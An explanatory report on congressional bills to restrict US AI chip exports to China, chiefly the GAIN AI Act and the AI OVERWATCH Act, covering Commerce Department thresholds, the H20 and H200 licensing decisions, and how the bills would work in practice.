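# Congressional proposals to tighten US controls on AI chip exports to China, including the GAIN AI Act

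## US chip export rules and the lawmakers who objected to sales to China

The United States restricts the sale to China of the processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of these chips, and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) is its main American rival. The restrictions began in October 2022, under President Biden, and Congress largely left them to the executive branch until 2025, when the second Trump administration began to permit sales it had just stopped. Members of Congress from both parties thought the administration too willing to allow sales and drafted bills to limit them. The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have given American buyers priority in buying scarce chips. Later bills would ban some sales for a fixed period, let Congress review others, or require a way to track a chip's location. None of these bills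 had become law at the start of December 2026, when congressional leaders were preparing to put several into the annual defence bill.

### How a chip comes under control

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of goods that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the list of controlled items and sets the technical limits that decide which chips belong on it. If a chip exceeds those limits and the buyer is in China, the exporter has to apply to BIS for a licence to sell it to that buyer. Approval then depends largely on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS will normally refuse but can still approve, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Under "case-by-case" review, BIS considers the application without that presumption.

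The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also has quicker tools. It can tell a company by letter that a particular chip needs a licence, even when the chip is below every published limit. It can also change its review policy immediately, because the 2018 act exempts such rules from the usual notice and public comment. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, took effect the day it was published. A president can therefore loosen or tighten chip sales without a vote, and much of the dispute with Congress is about that power.

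The October 2022 limits covered Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with the link between chips slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. In October 2023 BIS closed that loophole by using two other measures, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Performance density is TPP divided by the relevant area of the chip in square millimetres. It stops makers from avoiding the controls by selling small, fast chips that buyers can combine.

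Nvidia then built the H20, a reduced chip of the same "Hopper" generation as the H100, to fit beneath the new lines. It performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and its die measures about 814 square millimetres:

TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The rules control any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, whatever its size. They also control data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 meets neither pair of thresholds because its TPP is 32 below 2,400 and its density is 0.3 below 3.2.

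Neither measure counts memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads data from its memory. A language model reads its parameters from memory repeatedly as it generates text, so bandwidth often limits the speed of inference (running a trained model). Nvidia kept the H20's bandwidth high, at about 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for the H100. *The H20 Problem*, published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says the H20 is 20 percent faster than the banned H100 for inference and urges BIS to make bandwidth a third test.

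### The H20 and the Select Committee

In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all. The chip was still below the performance limits, but the government relied on a separate rule against exports for use in Chinese supercomputers. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, three of China's largest technology companies, had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion. The Institute for Progress estimated that they would have had to spread the chips over some 500 data centres to keep every site under the supercomputer limit, which nobody building for AI would do.

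The most persistent congressional critic of H20 sales has been the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which now also calls itself the Select Committee on China. The House created it in January 2023, by 365 votes to 65, to investigate and recommend policy. It can hold hearings, demand documents and publish reports, but it cannot send a bill to the House floor, so its members introduce bills in their own names and other committees take them up. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, has been chairman since 2024. In 2025, he and Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, then the committee's senior Democrat, proposed a House version of the priority rule for American buyers.

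The House Select Committee on China published a report in April 2025 on DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had startled Washington a few months earlier. Its investigators concluded that H20 chips had made R1 possible, and they faulted Nvidia for failing to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. The committee's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining US AI Advantage in Nvidia China Review* says the H20 ban "closely" followed the report, but the report is dated 16 April, and the Nvidia filing that the Congressional Research Service cites for the licence requirement is dated a week earlier, 9 April. The Research Service also names the older H800 as the chip DeepSeek used for its language model, so the committee's claim about the H20 and R1 is less secure than its wording suggests.

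The ban lasted three months. In July 2025, shortly after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Nvidia said the administration had assured it of H20 licences. The Hill reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal over Chinese rare earths and played down the chip as Nvidia's "fourth best".

Moolenaar replied to Lutnick on 18 July in a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025). He argued that the H20 should be compared with the chips Chinese buyers could get at home in quantity, not with other American products, because export controls exist to keep China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), from developing advanced AI. By that standard, the sales would help China a great deal. A Commerce official had estimated that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, could produce about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025, while American companies were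 expected to deploy more than 14 million. These figures count chips rather than computing power and compare one company's output with a whole country's purchases, but the gap is wide enough that the point still holds. Moolenaar also raised the supercomputer rule, citing reports that Tencent had trained a model on H20s, and warned that China would use the chips to build free models and make them the world's standard. He asked for a briefing on who would receive the chips, how many, and what had changed since the ban.

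In the Senate, Democrats including Mark Warner, Jack Reed, Elizabeth Warren, Christopher Coons and Charles Schumer also wrote to Lutnick. Their unease grew in August, when the administration approved sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 on condition that the government receive 15 percent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service pointed to two possible legal obstacles: the Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, and the export control statute bars BIS from charging fees for considering or issuing licences. Former officials objected that the United States, which had previously refused to bargain with China over security controls, now appeared to be selling exemptions from them.

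### The rolling technical threshold

In July, Moolenaar suggested that Commerce set a "floating" benchmark slightly above Chinese capability. He developed this into a rolling technical threshold in a second letter to Lutnick, dated 25 August 2025, which the House Select Committee on China (2025) released.

Under the proposal, the intelligence agencies would assess each year the best AI chip that China can make at commercial scale. BIS would then set limits on TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth so that American companies could sell China only chips that were at most marginally better than that one. BIS would also use its licences to hold China's total computing power, from domestic and imported chips combined, to a tenth of the American total. If the United States had 100 units of computing power and China had 4 from its own factories and 3 from imports, BIS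 could license another 3. The same threshold would apply to remote access, in which a Chinese company uses chips in a data centre over the internet without importing them. American firms would have priority over Chinese ones in buying hardware.

Moolenaar accepted the administration's premise that Chinese dependence on American hardware is worth preserving, and he wanted to sell just enough to preserve it. As Huawei improved, his quality limit would rise and allow better American chips, but China's growing output would fill more of its one-tenth quota and leave less room for imports. Once domestic chips alone filled the quota, American companies could sell nothing, and the dependence would end. Moolenaar expected controls on chipmaking machinery to keep this from happening soon. He also put no number on a "marginal" improvement, which would leave Commerce a good deal of the discretion he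 was trying to limit.

### From the B30A to the H200

By the time of the August letter, the argument had moved to Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. Nvidia was proposing the B30A, a Blackwell chip for China with about half the power of its best product. In the letter, Moolenaar rejected that comparison because a chip 50 percent below the American frontier could still be far ahead of any Chinese chip. MacKenzie's *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision* shows that supporters of tighter rules, including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, used the possibility of Blackwell sales to argue for legislation that autumn. After meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025, Trump said they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips but not Blackwell.

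In December 2025 President Trump announced a different concession, allowing Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States, which he called a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) estimated that the H200, the strongest Hopper chip, was six times as powerful as the H20, until then the best chip that Chinese firms could legally buy.

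The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out the decision in January 2026. For buyers in China and Macau, it moved chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions on American supply, security and testing. The H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of roughly 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. The Institute for Progress had wanted memory bandwidth used as an additional restriction, but BIS included it in a rule that loosened the controls. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the change in the bureau's announcement, saying that controls should evolve with technology and that H200 sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

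Senators Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Coons, a Delaware Democrat, had introduced a bill to forbid such licences a few days before Trump's announcement. Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick again on 28 January 2026, this time about Nvidia's conduct. MeriTalk reported that documents given to his committee showed Nvidia engineers helping DeepSeek to get more out of its H800s, and the PLA later used DeepSeek's models. When Xi visited Washington in September, Schumer accused Trump of being the first president to negotiate away export controls, and Warren wanted Congress to set the policy by law, with Huang "nowhere near the negotiating table", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). A White House spokesman answered that Democrats had "twiddled their thumbs" while Biden let critical technology leave the country, and that Trump's controls were the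 most rigorous in modern history.

By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 H200-class chips from Nvidia and AMD for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million requested, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*). Tencent and its subsidiaries were to get 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. The Pentagon lists both companies as having ties to the Chinese military. Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, which cited three people with knowledge of the matter. Yet in July he told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Sales then picked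 up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter before it stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

That was in November 2026, during a scandal over Huang's alleged affair with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose Nvidia chips Chinese firms use remotely. Huang resigned, and Nvidia soon reinstated him. On 16 November, Commerce issued a rule to block Chinese AI firms from remote access to advanced chips. In the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed the rule as an important step. As of early December 2026, companies may export the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips to China under licence, but not Blackwell chips or the newer Rubin generation. Nvidia is sending no H200s. Treasury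 Secretary Scott Bessent considers these restrictions sufficient. His critics reply that the restrictions rest on rules that Commerce can rewrite as quickly as it wrote them.

### What the objectors want to protect

Moolenaar's most frequent charge is that the Chinese military benefits from American chips. There is evidence for this, but it is indirect. The PLA has used models that Chinese companies built on American chips, and some licences were for companies on a Pentagon list, though several of those are also among China's biggest consumer businesses. Nvidia maintains that the Chinese military has not bought its chips. That would hardly settle the matter for Moolenaar, since the military can also use models trained for consumers.

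Preserving the American lead in computing power is a broader concern than military use. Someone with this concern would object to H200 sales even if the Chinese military never used the results, because the chips would help Chinese laboratories compete with American ones. That is a reason to cap China's total computing power, as the rolling threshold would, or to ban sales of the best chips.

Warren and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, focus more on domestic buyers, arguing that American companies and universities are waiting for chips and should not have to wait behind Chinese technology giants. This argument has the widest appeal but will last the shortest time, since it weakens as soon as supply catches up with demand.

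Some lawmakers also distrust the administration's bargaining over export controls. The administration tied H20 sales to rare earths, took a share of the sales revenue, and lifted licence requirements on chip-design software once China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. Democrats conclude that Trump cannot be trusted with the power, while Republicans tend to avoid saying so. In a television interview excerpted in the House Select Committee on China's *ICYMI* (2026), Moolenaar spoke of codifying the administration's own safeguards to give businesses certainty and keep policy consistent between presidents. Democrats can therefore vote for a bill to rebuke the president, and Republicans can vote for the same text to endorse his policy.

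Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, focuses on enforcement. His bill would require location tracking on advanced chips. Ricketts has another bill with Schumer and others that covers chipmaking equipment.

### Committees and the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee handle export controls. Tim Scott of South Carolina chairs the Banking Committee, and Warren is its senior Democrat. A standalone bill has to pass both committees and then get a floor vote in each chamber, where leaders control the schedule and, in the Senate, 41 members can usually hold it up. House Foreign Affairs approved a version of Cotton's bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, but even with that support it was still not law nine months later.

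Lawmakers can make chip export controls harder to veto by attaching them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. A president who dislikes one chip provision would have to veto the whole bill to block it. Congress has used this method for export controls before, passing the Export Control Reform Act as part of the defence bill for fiscal 2019.

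The Armed Services committees manage the defense bill, and leaders of both chambers settle the final text in negotiations that most members never see. In 2025 the Senate put the priority rule into its version, but the proposal by Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi never got a vote on the House floor, according to *"America First" for AI Chips*, a note by the law firm Baker Botts. In 2026 Roger Wicker, the chairman of Senate Armed Services, agreed to carry the Cotton and Ricketts bills. Scott did not signal support for the chip measures until 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico. According to Faisal, Scott's was the last approval the negotiators needed.

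Supporters of the bills also face a deadline, because any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. The Select Committee will lapse too unless the new House renews it, and the new majority will choose its chairman. Republicans did badly in the November 2026 elections, which Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, called "the worst election we've had since Watergate", according to ChinaTechNews' *Republicans Press for Answers on China, Nvidia and National Security* (2026). Moolenaar was still chairman on 2 December, when he questioned Nvidia's general counsel alongside the Foreign Affairs Committee, but he may not keep the post a month later.

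## The GAIN AI Act and priority for American buyers

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, would let a chipmaker sell to China only after American buyers had a chance to request the same chips. Its sponsors wrote several versions in the autumn of 2025. The latest is S. 3150, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), which Banks introduced on 6 November with Warren, Cotton, Schumer, Coons and David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican.

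### How a sale would proceed under S. 3150

S. 3150 covers the data-centre chips that BIS already controls and close substitutes for them. It also writes the existing TPP and performance density thresholds into law, so BIS could not exempt a chip from the priority rule by relaxing its own list. The bill adds a bandwidth test, which covers a chip if its memory bandwidth is at least 1,400 gigabytes a second, its bandwidth to other chips is at least 1,100, or the two total at least 1,700. After three years BIS could add further technical tests. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres are exempt.

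These buyers are companies that are located or headquartered in a country of concern, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one. There are about two dozen such countries, according to Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025). A Chinese cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary would count, but a Malaysian company that bought chips and rented them to Chinese customers would not, because the rule depends on who receives the chip and does not cover remote access.

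A seller with such a customer would first publish a notice inviting American buyers to inquire, and those buyers would have at least 15 business days to request all or part of the quantity. A buyer that asked would get preference if it took "material steps" to complete the purchase within another 15 business days. BIS would have to define "material steps" in regulations and specify when a seller could ignore a request made in bad faith. With the minimum notice period, the process would delay a sale to China by three weeks if no American buyer asked for the chips, and by up to six if one asked on the last day.

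The seller would then have to certify that it had made this offer and had no backlog of American orders for the chip or for a comparable one that relies on a similar production process, infrastructure or supply. It would also have to certify that it could not reasonably foresee the sale causing such a backlog, or reducing critical production capacity for American buyers, in the 12 months after export. It could not give foreign buyers better prices or terms than it gave American buyers.

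The bill would require BIS to deny any licence application that lacks the certification. BIS could still refuse a certified application on other grounds, so the bill would not entitle Nvidia to sell Blackwell chips to China.

S. 3150 would also loosen some controls by letting a "trusted United States person" send chips to countries that are not of concern without some of the licences now required, provided it kept ownership and control of the chips. To qualify, a company would have to meet security standards and pass annual audits or attest that it complied. Owners based in countries of concern could hold no more than 10 percent of the company, and it would have to keep at least half of its total computing power in the United States. The exemption would mainly suit large American firms that build data centres overseas.

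### How the bill narrowed

Banks and Warren had first filed the measure in September 2025 as SA 3714, an amendment to the annual defence bill that was much broader than the U.S. Senate's later *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). Exporters would have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere except to countries on three BIS lists of mostly friendly states. The priority rule applied only to countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo and countries that the Director of National Intelligence judged to be hosting, or intending to host, an embargoed country's military or intelligence facilities. SA 3714 also had no exemption for chips outside data centres, so it would have covered a gaming card with fast enough memory.

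The September text also included a non-binding statement of policy that Commerce should deny licences for the most powerful chips, including any with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and should restrict exports of weaker ones for as long as Americans were waiting for them. The statement shows that the sponsors originally wanted both to ban exports of the most powerful chips and to give American buyers priority for weaker ones, but S. 3150 kept only the second aim.

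Moolenaar offered nearly the same text in the House, as an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025). He added a separate test for chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, which SA 3714 had left out of its definition. The House passed its defence bill on 10 September without the measure. In the Senate, Wicker put it in his manager's amendment, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), and the Senate passed the defence bill 77 to 20 on 9 October. The vote is weak evidence of support for GAIN itself, because the measure was part of a package that Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* describes as noncontroversial amendments.

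The text that passed was still the broad version. *House/Senate Advance AI Provisions Via NDAA, Kicking Off Conference Process* (Pagano, Rickhoff and colleagues, 2025) lists it as section 6083 of S. 2296, with the licence requirement for most of the world and the September definition of a country of concern unchanged. Three weeks later, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced a narrower version, H.R. 5885, the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). S. 3150 followed within a week.

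| | SA 3714 (September) | H.R. 5885 (31 October) | S. 3150 (6 November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence needed for | Most countries outside three lists of friendly states | Buyers tied to countries of concern | Buyers tied to countries of concern |
| Content of the notice | Price, quantity and other terms | Left to BIS | Left to BIS, but sellers need not publish prices, contract terms or customers' names |
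| Time for Americans to ask | 15 business days | 15 days | 15 business days |
| Time to take material steps | None set | 15 business days | 15 business days |
| Foreseeable backlog | No time limit | 12 months | 12 months |
| Exemption for trusted US persons | No | Yes | Yes |
| BIS regulations due | 90 days | 120 days | 90 days |
| BIS may add chip tests | No provision | After 24 months | After 36 months |

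Neither chamber has voted on the narrower text. Negotiators left GAIN out of the final defence bill in December 2025, according to a news article reposted by Spiegelstuff (2025). AIP's *Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act* (2025) lists no action on S. 3150 after its introduction.

### An order for 10,000 H20s

Suppose that a Chinese cloud company wants 10,000 H20s and an American start-up wants 3,000 of them.

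The H20 meets none of the three performance tests in S. 3150, which copy BIS limits. The bill still covers the chip because its bandwidth, about 4,000 gigabytes a second, is almost three times the 1,400 threshold in the new bandwidth test.

Nvidia publishes its notice. Within 15 business days, the start-up asks for 3,000 chips, and within the next 15 it signs a contract and pays a deposit. If BIS accepts the contract and deposit as material steps, the start-up gets its chips. If the bill contained only the right of first refusal, Nvidia could now apply for a licence to sell the other 7,000 to China.

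It still has to certify that there is no backlog, and orders for newer chips might count as one. Suppose no other American wants an H20, but several are waiting for Blackwells. Taiwan's TSMC makes both generations on closely related processes, so the two chips plausibly share a "production process, infrastructure, or supply". Nvidia would answer that they are not "comparable", since a top Blackwell chip has roughly 15 times the H20's TPP, but the bill does not define that word. If BIS decided that similar production was enough, the waiting Blackwell orders would block all 7,000 H20s. Even one order could block them, because the definition of a backlog begins with "a request from a United States person" and sets no minimum size.

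Nvidia might win that argument and still fail the next part of the certification, on production capacity. That clause protects capacity for "a covered circuit", meaning any chip under the bill, which certainly includes Blackwells. If TSMC would have to make the 7,000 H20s on lines that could otherwise make Blackwells for Americans, Nvidia could hardly certify that the sale wouldn't take capacity from American buyers. H20s already in a warehouse would be easier to sell, since exporting them takes up no new capacity.

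Sellers have one more way to avoid the restrictions, because late orders count as a backlog only if the seller cannot fill them within "commercially standard" lead times. If every customer waits a year for a Blackwell, Nvidia could argue that a year is standard and that there is no backlog. BIS would have to settle this in its regulations. On a strict reading, the right of first refusal diverts 3,000 chips and the backlog rule stops the other 7,000, so the bill works as a ban for as long as Blackwells are scarce. The bill causes a delay of a few weeks if the rule is read leniently. Banks seems to have intended the strict reading. Washington Technology quotes him saying on Steve Bannon's podcast that companies could not export chips to China "if there is a backlog or demand for those chips" at home.

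### Were Americans waiting?

Trade lawyer Thomas Howell argues in a Center for Strategic and International Studies article, *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, that the bill solves a problem that does not exist. He cites Nvidia's assurance that it never deprives American customers to serve the rest of the world, and a July 2025 statement by White House science adviser Michael Kratsios that there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years.

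Supporters of the bill can point to Nvidia's own statements about demand. MacKenzie's statement for Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, notes that in late 2024 customers had booked Blackwell chips about 12 months ahead, and that Huang later told investors "everything's sold out". Warren's *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage of Landmark Bipartisan GAIN* raises the waiting times faced by buyers, especially small businesses and start-ups.

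There is good evidence of a shortage, at least of the newest chips, but less evidence that Chinese orders caused it, since neither Warren nor MacKenzie names in their statements an American company that lost its place to a Chinese one. But Nvidia's defence that it always serves Americans first is also awkward, because if that is true, the company could easily sign most of the certification, and the bill would mainly require it to keep doing what it says it already does.

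The bill would also do less for start-ups than Warren suggests. It would put them ahead of Alibaba in line for chips, but not ahead of Microsoft or Amazon, because S. 3150 gives officials no power to choose between American buyers.

### Vague terms and public notice

Brookings objects that BIS could easily second-guess a seller that had honestly foreseen no backlog, because shortages tend to look predictable in hindsight. A foundry's production problems could cause a shortage that the chip company had no way to prevent. And if a company quoted cautious delivery dates, regulators might consider a shorter time "standard."

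SA 3714 required sellers to certify that they "cannot foresee" a backlog, with no time limit and no definition of the term. The later bills, including S. 3150, add the word "reasonably", limit the forecast to 12 months, and count only documented requests that specify quantity, price and delivery time. They also judge what a seller can foresee by the material information it already has, including what it tells investors. That makes the test fairer, but it also means that if a chief executive says on an earnings call that everything is sold out, the statement becomes evidence against the company's export application. The standard lead time remains vague, and the worked example shows how much depends on it.

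Brookings argues that a Chinese buyer will negotiate differently if it knows an American buyer can take the deal away at the last minute. Rivals abroad could also use the public notices in their own bargaining. Brookings expects both effects to lower the value of American chips worldwide.

This objection is strong against the text the Senate passed, which would have required sellers to disclose the price and quantity of each planned sale, but weaker against S. 3150, which does not require them to publish customers' names, contract terms, delivery schedules or prices. Brookings published its commentary a month after the sponsors made that change. Competitors would still learn from a notice that a sale was pending, and Chinese buyers would still face weeks of uncertainty, so some might turn to Huawei. A fall in prices everywhere seems less likely, because when chips are scarce, an American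 who takes over a Chinese order is another willing buyer.

S. 3150 is less clear than SA 3714 and H.R. 5885 about what that American would pay. The other two let Americans buy on the terms already on offer. S. 3150 leaves this out and only forbids giving foreigners a better deal, so a seller and a start-up could disagree over the price until the 15 days ran out.

### Power, protectionism and the diffusion rule

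American companies may lack electrical power or data-centre space rather than chips. A Brookings commentary quotes Andrew Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, and Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, who both described such shortages at their companies in October 2025. The commentary discloses that Amazon and Microsoft donate to Brookings, but that gives little reason to discount its argument, because Microsoft supported the bill, according to Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it*.

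If power is the bottleneck, though, the bill will mostly stop restricting exports. Companies without the power to run more chips will order fewer, the backlog will shrink, and sellers will be able to make the certification they need to export. Jassy also thought the bottleneck might move to chips at some point. And Brookings' account of China's enormous energy buildout can support the opposite conclusion, because a country with plenty of electricity and too few good chips gains more from each imported chip than one with enough chips but too little electricity.

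Howell complains that export controls were meant to keep the most advanced technology from China, while GAIN rations older chips to favour American customers, which he calls protectionism. He treats chips such as the H20 as otherwise unrestricted, but BIS had required a licence for them since April 2025. He is right that the purpose changed, and supporters were open about it. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called putting the United States first "a badge of honor". Preserving the American lead in computing power could also justify the bill, but that aim fits a ban better than priority for American buyers, since S. 3150 would let China buy whatever Americans did not want.

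Howell also compares GAIN to the diffusion rule, the Biden administration's worldwide system of limits on AI chip exports, which the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025 before companies had to comply. By his account, the rule sorted countries into tiers and reserved at least half of American companies' AI chip production for domestic users. The comparison fits the Senate-passed text, which requires licences for exports to most of the world. It fits S. 3150 much less well, because that bill requires licences only for buyers tied to countries of concern and makes it easier for trusted American companies to build elsewhere. S. 3150 does resemble the Biden rule in requiring those companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

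Howell also warns that licensing paperwork could delay deliveries to Americans, whom the bill is supposed to help. That is a fair worry about SA 3714, which would require licences for much of the world and use an online portal for each planned sale to an embargoed country. Under S. 3150, the paperwork applies to sales tied to countries of concern, and most of those sales already need a licence. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, also opposed the bill, according to Briefly.

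### The supply conditions in the H200 rule

*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, a July 2026 press release from Senator Jim Banks's office, states that the administration's January 2026 rule on the H200 incorporated the "core principles" of GAIN. The rule incorporated GAIN's backlog test but not its right of first refusal.

Under the rule, an exporter that wants case-by-case review of a sale to China must certify that US supply is sufficient. The exporter may not fill the Chinese order if doing so would delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, taking normal lead times into account. This wording is broader than S. 3150's because it covers a shipment of H200s to China that would delay a Blackwell order in Texas, whether or not the two chips are "comparable". The exporter must also certify that the Chinese order will not divert foundry capacity, anywhere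 in the world, from equally or more advanced chips for American users.

The Bureau of Industry and Security added a cap that no version of GAIN contained. The total computing power of a given chip exported to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped of that chip to American customers since it came on the market. An order for 10,000 H200s would require earlier American sales of at least 20,000. A chip designed only for China, as the H20 was, could not be exported there at all if no American customer had bought it. The rule also requires independent testing in the United States, checks on the buyer's customers and a list of remote users in China and seven other places, none of which GAIN addressed.

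An American start-up gains much less from the rule than it would from GAIN. Nobody has to tell it about a pending sale to China, and it has no right to buy those chips. Its order counts only if the exporter reports that the sale would cause a delay, and the exporter has a strong incentive to find supply sufficient. The rule also lacks GAIN's ban on offering foreign buyers better terms. An exporter that cannot certify returns to the presumption of denial, under which BIS may still approve the sale, whereas S. 3150 would require BIS to refuse.

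BIS can check the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, and its approvals suggest that the conditions have not been very hard to meet. If all 879,868 H200-class chips it had approved by May 2026 fell under the rule, exporting them would require American sales of about 1.76 million of the same chips. That is possible for a popular product several years old, and a chip's Chinese quota grows as it ages. The condition on delays should be harder to satisfy in a shortage, but like GAIN, it does not count a long wait as a delay if long waits are normal. BIS could also delete any of these conditions without notice, which is one reason Banks moved on to the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to write the H200 rule's controls into law.

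## Bills to ban, review and track chip exports

The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of the most powerful AI chips to China and make Commerce notify Congress before licensing weaker ones. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs House Foreign Affairs, introduced the first version on 18 December 2025. Earlier that month, Ricketts and Coons had introduced a forerunner, the SAFE Chips Act, which would have blocked licences for 30 months. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* places the two bills in the same "legislative family". China could still get computing power in other ways under a sales ban, so separate bills deal with smuggled chips, rented chips and the machines China needs to make its own chips.

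### The chips that AI OVERWATCH would ban

Mast's original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (H.R. 6875, 2025), treated all advanced chips alike. It used the same technical tests as S. 3150, including the bandwidth test, so the H20 and the Blackwell chips were both "covered". Any buyer tied to a country of concern would need an individual licence, which Commerce could approve only after giving Congress 30 days' notice.

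The House Foreign Affairs Committee changed this before approving the bill 42 to 2, with one member voting present, on 21 January 2026. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) reports that the committee's text added a class of "restricted" chips whose export Commerce would always have to refuse, with no emergency waiver. Banks and Warren kept that class in S. 4456, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which they introduced on 30 April.

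Under S. 4456, a data-centre chip is restricted if its TPP is at least 21,000, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 21. The H200 meets neither test, with a TPP of about 15,800 and, on a die of 814 square millimetres, a density of about 19.4. A top Blackwell chip, with a TPP of roughly 35,000, is well over the 21,000 threshold. The density test matters most for a chip like the B30A. At half of a top Blackwell's TPP, or about 17,800, it would fall below 21,000, but on a single die the size of the H200's its density would be about 22, and Commerce would have to refuse the sale.

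S. 4456 also restricts any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that meets the older BIS thresholds, such as a TPP of 4,800. This test leaves out memory bandwidth, so a new chip with the H20's TPP and density but much faster memory would need a licence but would not be banned. Companies could therefore still design some new chips around the rules, although Khawam concludes that they could not.

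The ban in S. 4456 has no end date. Commerce could change the technical limits starting 24 months after it sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", but only if a majority of an interagency committee agreed and the change did not harm national security. The Senate's defence bill would shorten the ban from two years to 18 months, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news article reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. If Congress enacted the ban in December 2026 and the period began at once, an 18-month ban would end in June 2028, leaving Trump about seven months in office to license Blackwells, compared with a few weeks under a two-year ban.

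### How Congress would review other licences

For an H200 or another covered chip, Commerce would send the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees the application, the proposed licence and a set of certifications. Under S. 4456, it would have to certify that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not support or enable" the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern, and that the US government has no information to the contrary. Officials would probably struggle to certify this for Tencent or Alibaba while both are on the Pentagon's list.

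Commerce would also have to certify that the sale would not hurt the American advantage in installed computing power. Read literally, this requirement would block every sale, since each chip shipped to China adds to China's total. A lenient official could treat the effect of one shipment as negligible.

The versions differ most in what Congress could do with the notice. H.R. 6875 would forbid the licence if Congress enacted a joint resolution against it within the 30 days. The president can veto such a resolution, and the Constitution gives him ten days, not counting Sundays, to decide. If he took all ten, the two chambers would have less than three weeks to pass the resolution and override the veto by two-thirds majorities. H.R. 6875 would give these resolutions priority in both chambers. The version Mast proposed for the House defence bill in June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives'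 *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), omits that priority, so leaders could block a resolution by not scheduling a vote before the deadline.

S. 4456 requires the notice but sets out no resolution procedure. A summary of the bill by FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it, also lists only a "30-day congressional notification".

| | H.R. 6875 (December 2025) | S. 4456 (April 2026) | Mast's amendment (June 2026) | Defence bill (as reported) |
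|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the most powerful chips | Only a temporary freeze | No end date | No end date | 18 months |
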